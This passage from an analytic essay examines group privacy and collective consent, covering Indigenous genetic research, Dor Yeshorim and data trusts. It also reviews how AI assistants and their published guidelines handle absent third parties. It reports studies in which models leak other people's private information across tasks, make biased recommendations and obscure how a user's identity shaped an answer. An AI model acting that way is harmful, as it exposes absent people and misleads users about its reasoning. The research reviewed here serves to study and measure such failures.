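Miles has an excuse because his friend made the inference, but an assistant often makes the inference itself. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* explains that language models can derive sensitive attributes from seemingly innocuous inputs, even if the user never disclosed them. The user in case B may not have foreseen what the uploaded coordinates would reveal, but the assistant does not have that excuse, because it states the conclusion in its answer.

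Munch and Mainz's argument about databases supports this step. They argue that the owner of an anonymised database has a duty to prevent others from identifying the people in it, because the owner can learn about the risks from professional standards and records of earlier attacks. They were replying to a reviewer who objected that their view implied no such duty. The developer of an assistant is in a similar position, since it can test what its model infers from location histories or DNA files before releasing it. An ordinary user cannot be expected to run such tests. The developer can have a duty to make the assistant behave carefully, whether or not an AI system can have duties itself.

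However, the lack of an excuse does not establish a duty. Bolinger's condition is a minimum that any duty must meet, so the absent people also need an interest strong enough to justify this one. The duty would also mostly concern what the assistant does with its conclusion. The user in case B already knows where the congregation meets, so the danger comes from putting the address in a document that other people may read. Even someone who accepts the Inference Principle could agree, because the principle permits drawing the conclusion but not every use of it.

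The main argument against shifting responsibility is that the assistant does not know who will use its answer. The plan might stay on the user's phone, go to a spouse, or reach an employer who reports it to immigration officers. The assistant does not know the reader's intentions, just as Miles did not know about the friend's medical knowledge. A duty to prevent harm would therefore face the problem Munch and Mainz raised about sharing. The assistant would sometimes commit wrongs it could not have foreseen, and would often withhold a useful plan that no hostile person would have read. It may also not know what the congregation wants, since many congregations advertise their service times.

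The user is likely to know more about whether other members fear immigration officers and who will receive the plan. Responsibility should therefore depend on what each party knows, and the user keeps some responsibility.

This is a good argument against expecting an assistant to foresee every use of its answers, but a weaker one against a duty limited to familiar dangers. The owner of a database does not know who will attack it either, only what kinds of attack have happened before. Location data about worshippers has a similar record, as the Muslim Pro case shows. It would be unreasonable to demand the same care for most of what an assistant infers, such as that a user's colleagues prefer early meetings, because those inferences have no such record.

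An assistant can also warn the user that the plan reveals where the congregation meets, and a user who then forwards it can't claim not to have known. Munch and Mainz consider a similar reform, in which companies would clearly tell people what their data lets the companies infer about them and about others. They think this is possible in principle but very far from current practice, and note that many doubt notice and consent could work. A warning about one document, given just before the user sends it, seems more likely to work than a general privacy notice. But the user would then be making an informed decision for 49 other people who hadn't asked them to.

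## Who can consent for a group?

The user in case B cannot consent for the other 49 members of the congregation, but the congregation might be able to decide as a group. Collective consent is permission that a group gives or refuses through its own procedure, alongside or instead of individual consent. Most experience with it comes from research on Indigenous peoples, many of whom have governments or councils that can give or refuse consent on their behalf.

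### Consultation, consent and veto

A researcher who consults a community asks for its views but keeps the decision. A researcher who seeks its consent promises not to go ahead unless it agrees. A community has a veto if it can stop the work regardless of what the researcher has promised. These arrangements can look alike to outsiders because each usually begins with a meeting, so it helps to ask what would happen if the community said no.

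The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly consults groups. Its All of Us programme aims to gather DNA and health records from at least a million Americans. An invitation on NIH's *All of Us Research Program* page offered tribal leaders a 90-minute session in August 2026 about two new plans, one of which would include Native American participants' biological samples in studies with partners. Leaders who could not attend had another month to send written comments. NIH wanted their advice on protections and oversight, but the invitation did not offer any tribe the power to refuse.

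Consultation can still change what the programme does. NIH's *2023 Tribal Consultation Report* describes a pause the programme made after tribal leaders raised concerns about giving researchers Native participants' data. But many tribal bodies want more. The National Indian Health Board (NIHB) has called on NIH to ask each tribal nation for consent before collecting data or specimens from its members. A bill in the Navajo Nation Council's *Legislation 2026*, introduced in November, opposes using Navajo participants' samples in NIH's new plans until consultation has produced a framework for their use.

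Tribes can veto research on their own land. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* explains that a tribe can approve or reject every part of a study, including publication, and that this authority covers de-identified and aggregate data. A tribe can therefore control statistics that an individual could not control under European data protection law, which exempts anonymous data.

| | Who makes the decision | If the group refuses | Can a willing member still take part? |
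|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultation** | The researchers | The work may go ahead | Yes |
| **Seeking consent** | The group, then each participant | Researchers who keep their word stop | Not in that study |
| **Veto** | The group, then each participant | The group can stop the work | Only outside the group's jurisdiction |

Individual members can normally refuse under any of these arrangements, so collective consent restricts only those who want to take part. The Navajo Nation's review board, for example, requires researchers to obtain each participant's consent and to leave ownership of the data with the tribe, according to Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025).

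Whom to ask for consent, and about what, varies among peoples. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* found that some expect letters of support from community partners or a signed agreement, while others expect a council resolution or a formal meeting with leaders. A tribal leader in that study warned that a topic may be sensitive for one tribe but not for another, so one tribe's approval is a poor guide to another's.

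### The Navajo moratorium

The Navajo Nation halted genetic research in 2002 after its leaders consulted traditional healers and Navajo people with medical and scientific training. A major reason was that it had no policy for judging such research, and the moratorium was supposed to last until the nation had one.

The Navajo Nation still has no policy to replace its moratorium on genetic research. In 2017 the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported that leaders, researchers and even medicine men were close to a consensus on lifting the ban. But the Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026) shows the group still discussing "initial work plans" in March. Five of the 14 places on its list had no name beside them, including the one for a medicine person or spiritual adviser and all three for community representatives.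 The moratorium was meant to be temporary but has lasted 24 years. Replacing a moratorium is harder than imposing one, which takes a single council vote, because people have to agree on what they would allow.

The moratorium also applies only within the nation's borders. Undark's *For Vulnerable Populations, the Thorny Ethics of Genetic Data Collection* reported that All of Us had already collected data from about 1,600 Native Americans, some in cities where researchers do not need a tribe's approval. USET SPF (2023), which represents tribes in the southern and eastern United States, told NIH that tribes count their citizens as part of the community wherever they live, so a review board that tribes designate should cover every Native participant. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion among 36 specialists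 about who should approve such research. Solidarity emerged as a basic reason for tribes to review studies of their people on and off tribal land.

The tribes have a good statistical argument, since a finding about Navajo volunteers in Phoenix would apply just as well to people on the reservation who had refused. But this shows only that people on the reservation have a stake in the decision. Ashkenazi Jews in New York likewise have a stake in whether those in London take part in research, and few people would let them forbid it. The Navajo case differs because the volunteers are citizens of a nation with its own government. That gives them a strong reason to respect its decision, though it is less clear that a government should be able to overrule an adult who lives elsewhere and wants to join a medical study.

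### The San genomes

In 2010 the journal Nature published genetic analyses of four elderly San men from Namibia and of Archbishop Desmond Tutu. The San are Indigenous peoples who live in scattered communities across southern Africa. The study met the usual standards. Scientific American reported that the Namibian government and ethics committees at the scientists' universities in three countries had approved it, and that the researchers had filmed the men giving verbal consent.

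The Working Group of Indigenous Minorities in Southern Africa (WIMSA) nevertheless wrote to Nature accusing the researchers of "absolute arrogance, ignorance, and cultural myopia". The San leader Andries Steenkamp and the lawyer Roger Chennells later argued that the researchers should not have relied on the consent of four individuals. San leaders also considered some of the conclusions private and insulting, and these concerned many more people than the four who had consented.

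Three San groups in South Africa responded in 2017 with a code of ethics. GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers* quotes Steenkamp as saying that researchers, like visitors, should knock at the front door and not come in through the window. The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) demands respect for the community as well as for individuals. It also asks researchers to let the San contribute at every stage, because the San have sensitivities that outsiders don't know about. Researchers are expected to submit their proposals to a panel of community members. A news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society notes that the code has no legal force, but that the San can refuse to work with any institution whose staff ignore it.

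The code would probably not have settled the original dispute. The groups that wrote it represent about 8,000 people in South Africa, but the four men lived in Namibia. Vanessa Hayes, the geneticist who obtained their consent, told Undark that she had been working in these communities for more than a decade. She said that when she went back and asked about WIMSA, people told her they had never heard of it and did not want it to represent them. She also said that the band and the family had decided collectively to take part. Hayes was defending her own study, so some caution is needed. But if her account is right, both sides accepted that a group should agree and differed only over which group.

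### A community that limited what anyone would learn

The Orthodox Jewish organisation Dor Yeshorim took a different approach. Rabbi Josef Ekstein founded it in New York in 1983 after losing four children to Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. A child can inherit the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the same gene. Carriers are healthy, but where families arrange introductions, a known carrier and their siblings might find it harder to marry.

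Dor Yeshorim therefore tests young people without telling them their results. Each receives an identification number. When two people are considering marriage, they submit both numbers and learn only whether the match is compatible. If both are carriers of the same disease, the organisation tells them so and offers counselling.

This hides nearly everything that could cause stigma. About 1 in 30 Ashkenazi Jews carry a Tay-Sachs variant. If couples form without regard to it, both partners will be carriers in about

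1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900

of them. Among 900 couples there would be about 60 carriers, and only two of the 60 would find out. The other 58 would have had the full benefit of the test, as far as this marriage was concerned, without learning anything that could embarrass them or their relatives.

Each person decides whether to join the scheme, and no assembly of Orthodox Jews voted for it. Its design is collective, because community leaders endorsed it and it works only if most people use it. This creates pressure to join, since a student who declines the test in a school where nearly everyone takes it may seem to have something to hide. Critics also object that the organisation knows a fact about people's own bodies and does not tell them. Someone who later marries outside the scheme would have to take another test.

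The design suits diseases that a child can inherit only if both parents are carriers. It would be indefensible for the BRCA founder variants in case A, because they endanger the carrier, who needs the result to decide about screening or surgery.

### Juengst's objection

In 1998 the bioethicist Eric Juengst argued that using groups as gatekeepers to genetic research was "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless". Geneticists who study human variation are interested in populations whose members have tended to have children with one another. Nobody knows the exact boundaries of such a population until the research is done, so nobody can ask its permission beforehand. It also has no leaders or common purposes, and Juengst doubted that it had any moral standing.

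Researchers could instead ask a recognised social group that roughly matches the population, but they would then be using that group as a stand-in and attaching its name to whatever they found. Asking the group's permission would not protect it, because people with the same ancestry who live elsewhere or belong to a different group could take part and produce the same findings. The BRCA founder variants show this mismatch, since some carriers have no known Jewish ancestry and no Jewish organisation could have spoken for them. Juengst concluded that unless researchers could avoid singling out social groups, individuals might have to protect the groups they cared about, and scientists might have to warn them that they needed to.

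His objection is much weaker against tribes. A tribe has a list of members and a government, and its authority comes from being a political community, not from its members' genes. Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the University of Cape Town, made a similar distinction in Undark. She suggested that collective consent may make sense for a small rural community, but there are more than 20 million Yoruba in several countries, and "who would you even talk to?" She thinks researchers should consider how to respect such a people without seeking its permission.

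Another reply, following Floridi's point about the retailer in Oxford, is that researchers who set out to report something about "the San" have already decided whom their work is about. But that decision does not settle who may consent on the San's behalf. The sociologist Jenny Reardon also warned in Undark that people who try to democratise genetics will have the same difficulty defining groups as the scientists they criticise.

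Morris Foster, Richard Sharp and colleagues argued in 1999 that asking a community about a study can be worthwhile even if nobody has the authority to approve it. Members may foresee harms that an ethics committee would miss. The Havasupai could have told a geneticist that research on their migration would contradict their account of where they came from. This is a strong case for consulting a group, though it does not justify giving the group a veto. It holds despite all of Juengst's points, because bad representatives can still supply good information.

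A group's refusal can be useful even though, as Juengst rightly says, it seldom prevents a finding, because the group may care about its part in the research as well as the result. Carletta Tilousi complained of what researchers had done with Havasupai blood, which a refusal would have prevented. In case B, refusal could also prevent the finding itself, because nobody can work out the congregation's timetable from another congregation's habits.

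### Members who disagree

Suppose the congregation votes 45 to 5 to let an assistant share its timetable. The 45 have secure citizenship and would like more visitors, while the five could be deported. The vote is fair by ordinary standards, but other people are still accepting a risk on behalf of the five, as they did before for all 49.

The congregation could require everyone to agree. A San representative quoted in !Khwa ttu's *The San Code of Ethics* describes a similar process, in which the go-ahead comes "only if all are satisfied". But a single objection would then block a proposal, and in a group of 50 somebody is likely to object. Unanimity suits decisions where disclosure could be disastrous and staying silent does little harm. It would be a bad rule for medical research, where the members who block a study may not be the ones who need it.

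A group could also give more say to the members with the most to lose. This seems the fairest arrangement for the congregation, but to get the extra say, members would have to reveal that they were at risk. A secret ballot in which a handful of objections could block the proposal would avoid that.

Leaders can also misuse consent procedures. In one South African case, people who claimed to represent a community tried to dictate whom a researcher could interview. Such gatekeepers can keep out opinions they dislike while claiming to protect the community, so it matters whether members can still speak for themselves. A council may reasonably refuse to endorse a study or hand over its records, but it needs a much better reason to stop a member from describing their own life to a researcher or an AI assistant.

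### Groups without institutions

Many people affected by group inferences have no council to consent for them. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen gives an example in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Adam shares a photograph of his tattoo, and a company uses it to train a system that links tattoos to gangs. The authorities then use the system to detain Ben, a stranger to Adam who has the same tattoo.

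Viljoen distinguishes Adam's "vertical" relation with the company from his "horizontal" relation with Ben. Most privacy reforms improve the vertical relation, for example by paying Adam for his data or giving him more control over it. Neither helps Ben, who might object just as strongly if Adam had been well paid. Even if Adam refused, it would do little for Ben, because the company can find other photographs of the same tattoo.

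Viljoen concludes that people should settle such questions through democratic institutions in which Ben's interests count as much as Adam's. A public body would decide which uses of data are acceptable, and individuals could not override its decisions by consenting. On her account, the body could also be justified in requiring data from people who would prefer not to give them, if the purpose were important enough, such as managing a city's water during a drought.

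A majority may, however, be happy for the authorities to detain Ben. Viljoen would answer that a decision that disregards Ben's equal standing is not democratic in her sense. This condition is reasonable, but it means a vote alone cannot make the inference legitimate, and a body such as a court has to protect people like Ben from the voters. In case B, the members at greatest risk may not be citizens, in which case they could not vote on the rules.

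In *Predictive Privacy* (2023), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that predicting sensitive facts about people without their knowledge or against their will violates their privacy, even if the prediction relies entirely on other people's data. A minority who share their data willingly can make everyone else predictable. Mühlhoff therefore wants collective data protection, which would regulate the ability of trained models to make such predictions as well as the collection of data.

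European law already lets organisations use personal data only for a stated purpose, and he and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed extending this principle to models. If patients let a hospital train a model to detect depression from speech, for instance, an employer could not later use that model on job applicants. The rule would protect applicants even if they had not organised or did not know the model existed. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which developers train for almost any task. The stated purpose would either be too broad to exclude anything or have to list forbidden uses one by one.

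Data trusts and data cooperatives are meant to be the missing institution. In the trusts Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019, people would pool their rights over their data and appoint a trustee legally bound to act in their interests. Members could choose between trusts with different policies and leave if dissatisfied. In a cooperative, the members own the organisation and usually have one vote each. The Swiss cooperative MIDATA, for example, lets members store their health data and decide which studies may use them.

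Either could negotiate better terms than a single person, and carriers of a founder variant might well want one to fund research while denying insurers their data. But a trust binds only those who join. Even if one enrolled 99% of a large group and withheld all their data, the remaining 1% could be enough to reveal roughly how common a trait is in the whole group, as in the earlier example of 9,000 people. Members would then lose the benefits of sharing and gain little secrecy. Trusts are therefore better at directing data towards good uses than at preventing bad ones.

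### When a state decides for everyone

A government can bind even the people who would not have joined. Since April 2025, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has barred or restricted transactions that would give certain countries bulk data about Americans. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, CU Anschutz's guide for its researchers, lists those countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. According to Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, the threshold is 10,000 people for health data and 100 for genomic data. For precise location data, it is about 1,000 devices. The rule applies even if the names have been removed.

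When the department proposed the rule in 2024, it refused to exempt data whose subjects had agreed to the transfer. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, welcomed the refusal and quoted the department's reasoning that individuals' decisions in aggregate "help create the national security risk". The final rule contains exemptions for financial services and some clinical research, among other things, but none for consent. In the terms used above, the department consulted the population through two rounds of public comments and then decided on its behalf.

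Viljoen makes the same argument about Adam, and here a government has acted on it. The department also warned that foreign governments could use such data to intimidate marginalised communities, and cited research on how location records reveal visits to places of worship. It added in *Justice Department Issues Final Rule Addressing Threat Posed by Foreign Adversaries' Access* that AI makes large datasets easier to exploit.

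However, the congregation in case B would get little from the rule. Fifty phones fall far below the threshold, although a broker's full dataset would exceed it. The rule does protect location data from around government facilities in any quantity. More importantly, the members fear American immigration officers, and the rule leaves a broker free to sell their locations to an American agency. A state that decides for a whole population will tend to protect it from the dangers the state recognises, which are unlikely to include the state itself.

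### What an assistant could use

Indigenous organisations have begun to apply collective consent to AI. Many start from the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all the FAIR principles and still do nothing for the people they describe. But CARE is a statement of aims and doesn't specify which body should exercise a people's authority over its data, so it does not resolve disputes like the one between Hayes and WIMSA.

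Speakers at a United Nations event in August 2025 asked AI developers to obtain free, prior and informed consent, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Indigenous leaders urge AI safeguards, assert data sovereignty*. This means a community agrees voluntarily, before the work begins, and with a proper understanding of it. It is too late to get prior consent for models already trained on Indigenous languages and histories, but consent could still govern new data and new uses.

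Some institutions now have working rules. The Cherokee Nation adopted an AI policy in June 2025 that created a committee to approve, prohibit or limit proposed AI tools and uses, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture*. The committee oversees the nation's own work and has no power over what a stranger asks a chatbot about Cherokee people. The Arizona Department of Health Services went further in April 2026 with a policy on tribal health data, described in the Native Nations Institute's *ADHS and Tribal Nations Advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy*. The policy binds the department's staff and contractors, so an outside body that holds the data has accepted limits on its own conduct. An AI company could do the same. The Navajo Nation may prefer to keep the technology out, since another bill introduced there in November would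 declare an indefinite moratorium on generative AI and data centre development within its territory.

None of these bodies could approve answers one at a time. Undark reported that approving a study can take months even where an established organisation exists. An assistant has to answer in seconds. Asking each time would also expose the user's private information to the people it was meant to protect. The assistant could not ask the congregation whether the weekly plan may include its address without revealing what the user had been discussing. In case A, asking the user's sister for permission would reveal that the user had taken a DNA test.

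Rules that a group sets in advance avoid both problems. The Cherokee committee can decide on a type of use once, and Dor Yeshorim can answer a couple's question in a phone call because its founders settled long ago what callers may learn. Similarly, the organisation Local Contexts helps Indigenous communities attach digital labels to recordings and other material. An assistant could read such a label in a fraction of a second. The label can indicate, for instance, that a song is sacred or that people should hear it only in a certain season.

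But labels work for material that already exists, and a group inference usually doesn't exist until the assistant makes it. No file contained the congregation's timetable, so nobody could have labelled it. A useful rule would have to describe a kind of conclusion, such as where a religious group meets, and what the assistant may do with it. The rule might let a member see the address but keep it out of documents meant for other people.

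The rule should also leave members free to learn about themselves. A Dor Yeshorim participant who later asks an assistant to read their own DNA file has changed their mind about a voluntary arrangement. The community has no good reason to stop them, though it has a better case for objecting if the assistant passes the result to a matchmaker.

A tribe could publish rules like these under its own name, and a developer could check that they came from its government. The congregation could not safely do so, because requesting secrecy would mean telling the developer that it existed and had something to fear, and a register of such requests would be very useful to an immigration officer. Hidden groups and groups that have never organised therefore need a general rule that covers all places of worship, or all genetic predictions about relatives, without anyone having to ask for it. Someone outside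 the group would have to write that rule, and it would sometimes differ from what a particular congregation wanted.

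## What do today's assistants do about absent people?

Developers of AI assistants are outsiders who already write general rules of this kind, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs. Both companies ask their models to consider people outside the conversation. But their privacy rules, like the tests researchers have run, are mostly about individuals rather than groups.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

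*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests Claude should take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The main examples of other people are participants in the conversation, such as the opposing side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them but should not represent their interests.

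The congregation in case B takes no part in the conversation, so a broader rule applies. If a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Claude should try to do what is most beneficial, as a contractor builds what the client wants but obeys the safety codes that protect others. The comparison suits absent people because safety codes protect neighbours and future tenants whom the contractor will never meet. But no such code covers what an assistant may infer about a congregation, so Claude has to use its judgement.

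Anthropic lists factors to guide that judgement. In case B, several favour caution. Deportation is severe and hard to reverse, the plan could expose 49 other people, some of them are vulnerable, and only the user has consented. Other factors favour writing the plan. Most such plans will never reach a hostile reader, and an immigration agency may be able to buy the same information. Any harm would also depend on someone else's free choice, and Anthropic generally treats such harm as less serious than harm Claude does directly. Anthropic also warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and against adding unnecessary warnings. It gives the factors no fixed weights, so two careful readers could reach different answers.

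Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked. If the user asks for the address of Friday's service, Claude is following an instruction by giving the address. But if the user asks only for a summary of free evenings to send to an employer, and Claude fills the Friday slot with the name and address of a place of worship, Claude has chosen to include that detail. The distinction helps the congregation because users in case B rarely need to ask for the revealing detail.

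The constitution's list of values that Claude should weigh includes "protection of vulnerable groups", but the entry on privacy refers to individuals: "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance". Claude could combine the two entries and conclude that it should avoid exposing a vulnerable group, though the list doesn't require this. None of the seven "hard constraints", which Claude must obey whatever the circumstances, concerns privacy or discrimination. Anthropic's example of consent is a user who wants information that could harm only themselves, so it doesn't address who could consent for anyone else.

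Anthropic also recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". This is policy-level reasoning, which judges an answer by the effect of giving it to everyone who asks. The exercise works well for a question about dangerous household chemicals, where the risk comes from a few of the people asking. In case B, nearly everyone asking means well and the risk comes from people who read the answer later, so Claude would have to imagine 1,000 employers as well as 1,000 users.

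Anthropic does not publish some of the more specific guidelines it uses in training, so it may have a rule about group inferences that outsiders cannot see.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that are not limited to users. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier also aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others".

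The new version also has a section on memory and context, which the German technology site KIberblick describes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under this section, a model should not use or mention something it knows about a user merely because the information is available. It should respect "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flowing in line with the norms of the setting it came from. In OpenAI's example, a user who has told the model that she is pregnant later asks for a draft to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

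An assistant could apply the same rule to case B by keeping the congregation's address in the user's own plan and leaving it out of a version for an employer. But the model would then have to recognise an interest that the user has never expressed and may not share. Almost anyone would realise that the pregnant user might not want her colleagues to know, whereas the congregation's timetable is other people's secret, and the user may not know that it is secret.

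Another rule in the section is that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred. The rule seems aimed at wrong assumptions about the user, but it could also help absent people. A model that tracks its inferences is more likely to notice that it inferred where the congregation meets without being told.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one. Developers and users cannot override rules at the "root" level. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on using these rules to stop models from exposing "private personal information" or breaking the law, and less on using them to prevent physical harm, which Mowshowitz thinks is a mistake. OpenAI has also moved its rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to one that users can explicitly override. This may matter to absent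 people because harm to them is often a side effect of a task, although users may already have had much the same power in practice.

The phrase "private personal information" suggests that OpenAI also thinks of privacy as belonging to individuals. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines an earlier version of the Model Spec, which had one rule headed "Protect people's privacy" and another against hateful content directed at "protected groups". That version explicitly protected groups from abuse, but it is unclear whether its privacy rule covered anything beyond each person's privacy. The rule may therefore not cover the address where a religious group meets, and the GDPR probably doesn't either.

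Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. But such tests can only check what the document specifies, so a model could expose a group and still score perfectly if the document has no rule about doing so.

### Do models notice whose data they have?

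Other people's information often enters conversations with assistants. Hussain and colleagues cite an analysis of real chatbot conversations. In one, a journalist pasted in WhatsApp messages containing information about third parties to get help with an article. Hussain and colleagues' own benchmark, IDP-Bench, tests whether models recognise that such data concern several people.

The study uses 97 scenarios involving data such as group photos, contact lists, shared locations and meeting notes. Each scenario describes in six sentences who has the data and who might receive them, then gives a vague instruction to share something. The researchers withheld a seventh sentence that explained what sharing would reveal about the other people. They asked each model nine questions, in five wordings, and had two other models grade the answers.

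| Task | Result for the eight models | Score for always giving the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the data belong to several people | Six scored above 90% | 100%, by answering "yes" |
| Name the other people affected | Seven scored below 74% | No single answer would work |
| Judge whether sharing is appropriate | Five scored below 77% | 100%, by answering "no" |

The high scores for recognising shared data are weak evidence of understanding, because the correct answer was "yes" every time. Naming the other people is a better test, since a model has to find them in the text. Most models got more than a quarter of these answers wrong. An assistant that cannot identify the other people in a document is unlikely to consider their interests when using it.

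For the question about sharing, the correct answer is always "no" because every scenario describes a violation. The test can show that five models were too willing to share, but a model that refused to share anything, even the details of a birthday party with the guests, would get a perfect score.

All eight models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, released in 2024 and far behind today's best. Hussain and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at judging whether sharing was appropriate, so current ones would probably score higher. The models' answers to the questions about shared data also changed considerably with the wording, which suggests their grasp of the idea was fragile.

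Even a model that scores well might not act accordingly. PrivacyLens, the earlier benchmark that Hussain and colleagues built on, compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their actions during tasks. The two often differed, and leading models of 2024 leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions. An assistant could therefore correctly answer that a congregation's timetable is sensitive and still paste it into an email.

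### Assistants with memory

An assistant with memory can move information from one setting to another long after the user has forgotten sharing it. CIMemories, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this using invented users, each with more than 100 recorded attributes. A given attribute is necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. For example, a medical condition may belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

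The worst model tested revealed up to 69% of the attributes it should have withheld. GPT-5's violation rate was only 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Models that leaked less also tended to leave out information the task required.

The increase over time is the most important result for the congregation. Suppose an assistant has only a 1% chance of putting the meeting place into any one document where it does not belong. After 40 such documents, the chance that it has done so at least once is

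1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

A hostile reader needs only one revealing answer. An assistant could therefore look safe in a test of single answers even though a year of its weekly plans would expose the group.

Chen and colleagues describe research in which models leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one ones. A disclosure in a group also reaches more people. They also report that deleting or restricting information in a memory shared by several users did not always work consistently for all of them. Someone who persuaded a fellow member to delete the congregation's address therefore could not be sure it was gone.

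CIMemories measures whether an assistant protects the person it serves. The attributes it tests belong to the user, so an assistant could score perfectly by learning which facts embarrass that user, without considering anyone else.

### Whom the research covers

Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found 118 distinct risks, 94 of which were supported by the studies' own evidence, such as experiments or interviews. Workplaces and other organisations were the most common setting, with 31 risks, followed by personal assistants that communicate with outsiders, with 25. Only seven risks arose in healthcare.

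People other than the main user appeared 123 times, and 100 of those appearances involved direct contact with the assistant or its messages. In the remaining 23, the assistant affected people who were not using it. Eight of these involved people whose information was in the user's files, and the other 15 involved people affected through sensors or an assistant's actions in a shared space. For example, a note-taking assistant may record everyone at a meeting.

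This imbalance partly reflects what the reviewers looked for. They searched for terms such as "bystander", "non-user" and "third-party", but not for "stereotype", "discrimination" or "ethnicity". They excluded research that used a language model only to classify or predict, and they required that another person had entered the assistant's setting. This requirement leaves out people affected only by a general pattern, such as the insurance applicant with a Jewish surname. The review is good evidence that research on assistants pays little attention to people affected indirectly, but it could not have found most of the research on group inferences, which developed separately as the study of bias.

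### How much can models infer?

Models can infer a great deal that people have not stated. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess eight attributes, including location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labellers' answer about 85% of the time. In *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Weidi Luo and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 images and found that the models were consistently better than non-experts at working out where the pictures had been taken.

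Today's models are probably at least as capable as these results show, although newer models may refuse such requests more often. More refusals would make little difference in case B, because the user has supplied the coordinates and wants help with a calendar, so the request looks nothing like an attempt to locate someone.

In both experiments, the researchers asked the models to guess. It matters just as much whether a model infers someone's group without being asked and lets that affect its answer. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by giving models texts in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical criminal trials, convicted them in about 69% of cases,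 compared with 62% for speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models more positive when asked openly about Black people, but it had not removed this hidden prejudice.

A model can apply a generalisation about a group even if neither the user nor the model ever names the group. Rules against mentioning sensitive information would not prevent this, because the model mentions none.

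### Advice that depends on the user's group

Chatbots also give different recommendations to users from different groups. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) studied four American racial groups and several widely used chatbots. The chatbots' recommendations followed racial stereotypes whether users stated their race or only hinted at it. When asked, the chatbots tended to obscure how the user's identity had influenced the answer.

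Housing recommendations can affect people who never use the assistant. Under American law, estate agents may not steer clients towards or away from an area because of their race. In an audit of GPT-4 published in 2024, Eric Justin Liu and colleagues asked it for housing recommendations on behalf of people of different races and found evidence of racial steering. Many home seekers might not notice or mind, since each sees only one list and may like the neighbourhoods on it.

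The effect is easier to see across a city. Suppose two groups of equal size are moving in, and each would otherwise split evenly between a northern and a southern district. If an assistant's advice leads 60% of the first group to choose the north and 60% of the second to choose the south, the first group will make up 60% of newcomers to the north instead of 50%. The advice has changed the decision of only one mover in ten. The result would affect existing residents and their children's schools, but an audit that compares the answers given to individual users does not measure this effect.

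The evidence of unequal treatment is more extensive in medicine. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and changed only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate, and advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income. In a smaller 2025 study, Ayoub Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four models ten psychiatric cases. The diagnoses showed little racial bias, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American.

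Some group-based medical answers are wrong because the generalisation behind them is false. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions that touched on discredited beliefs about race, such as the idea that Black people have thicker skin. Every chatbot repeated at least some of these beliefs. Fixing this by training models to treat everyone alike would fail the user in case A, who needs an answer that takes ancestry into account.

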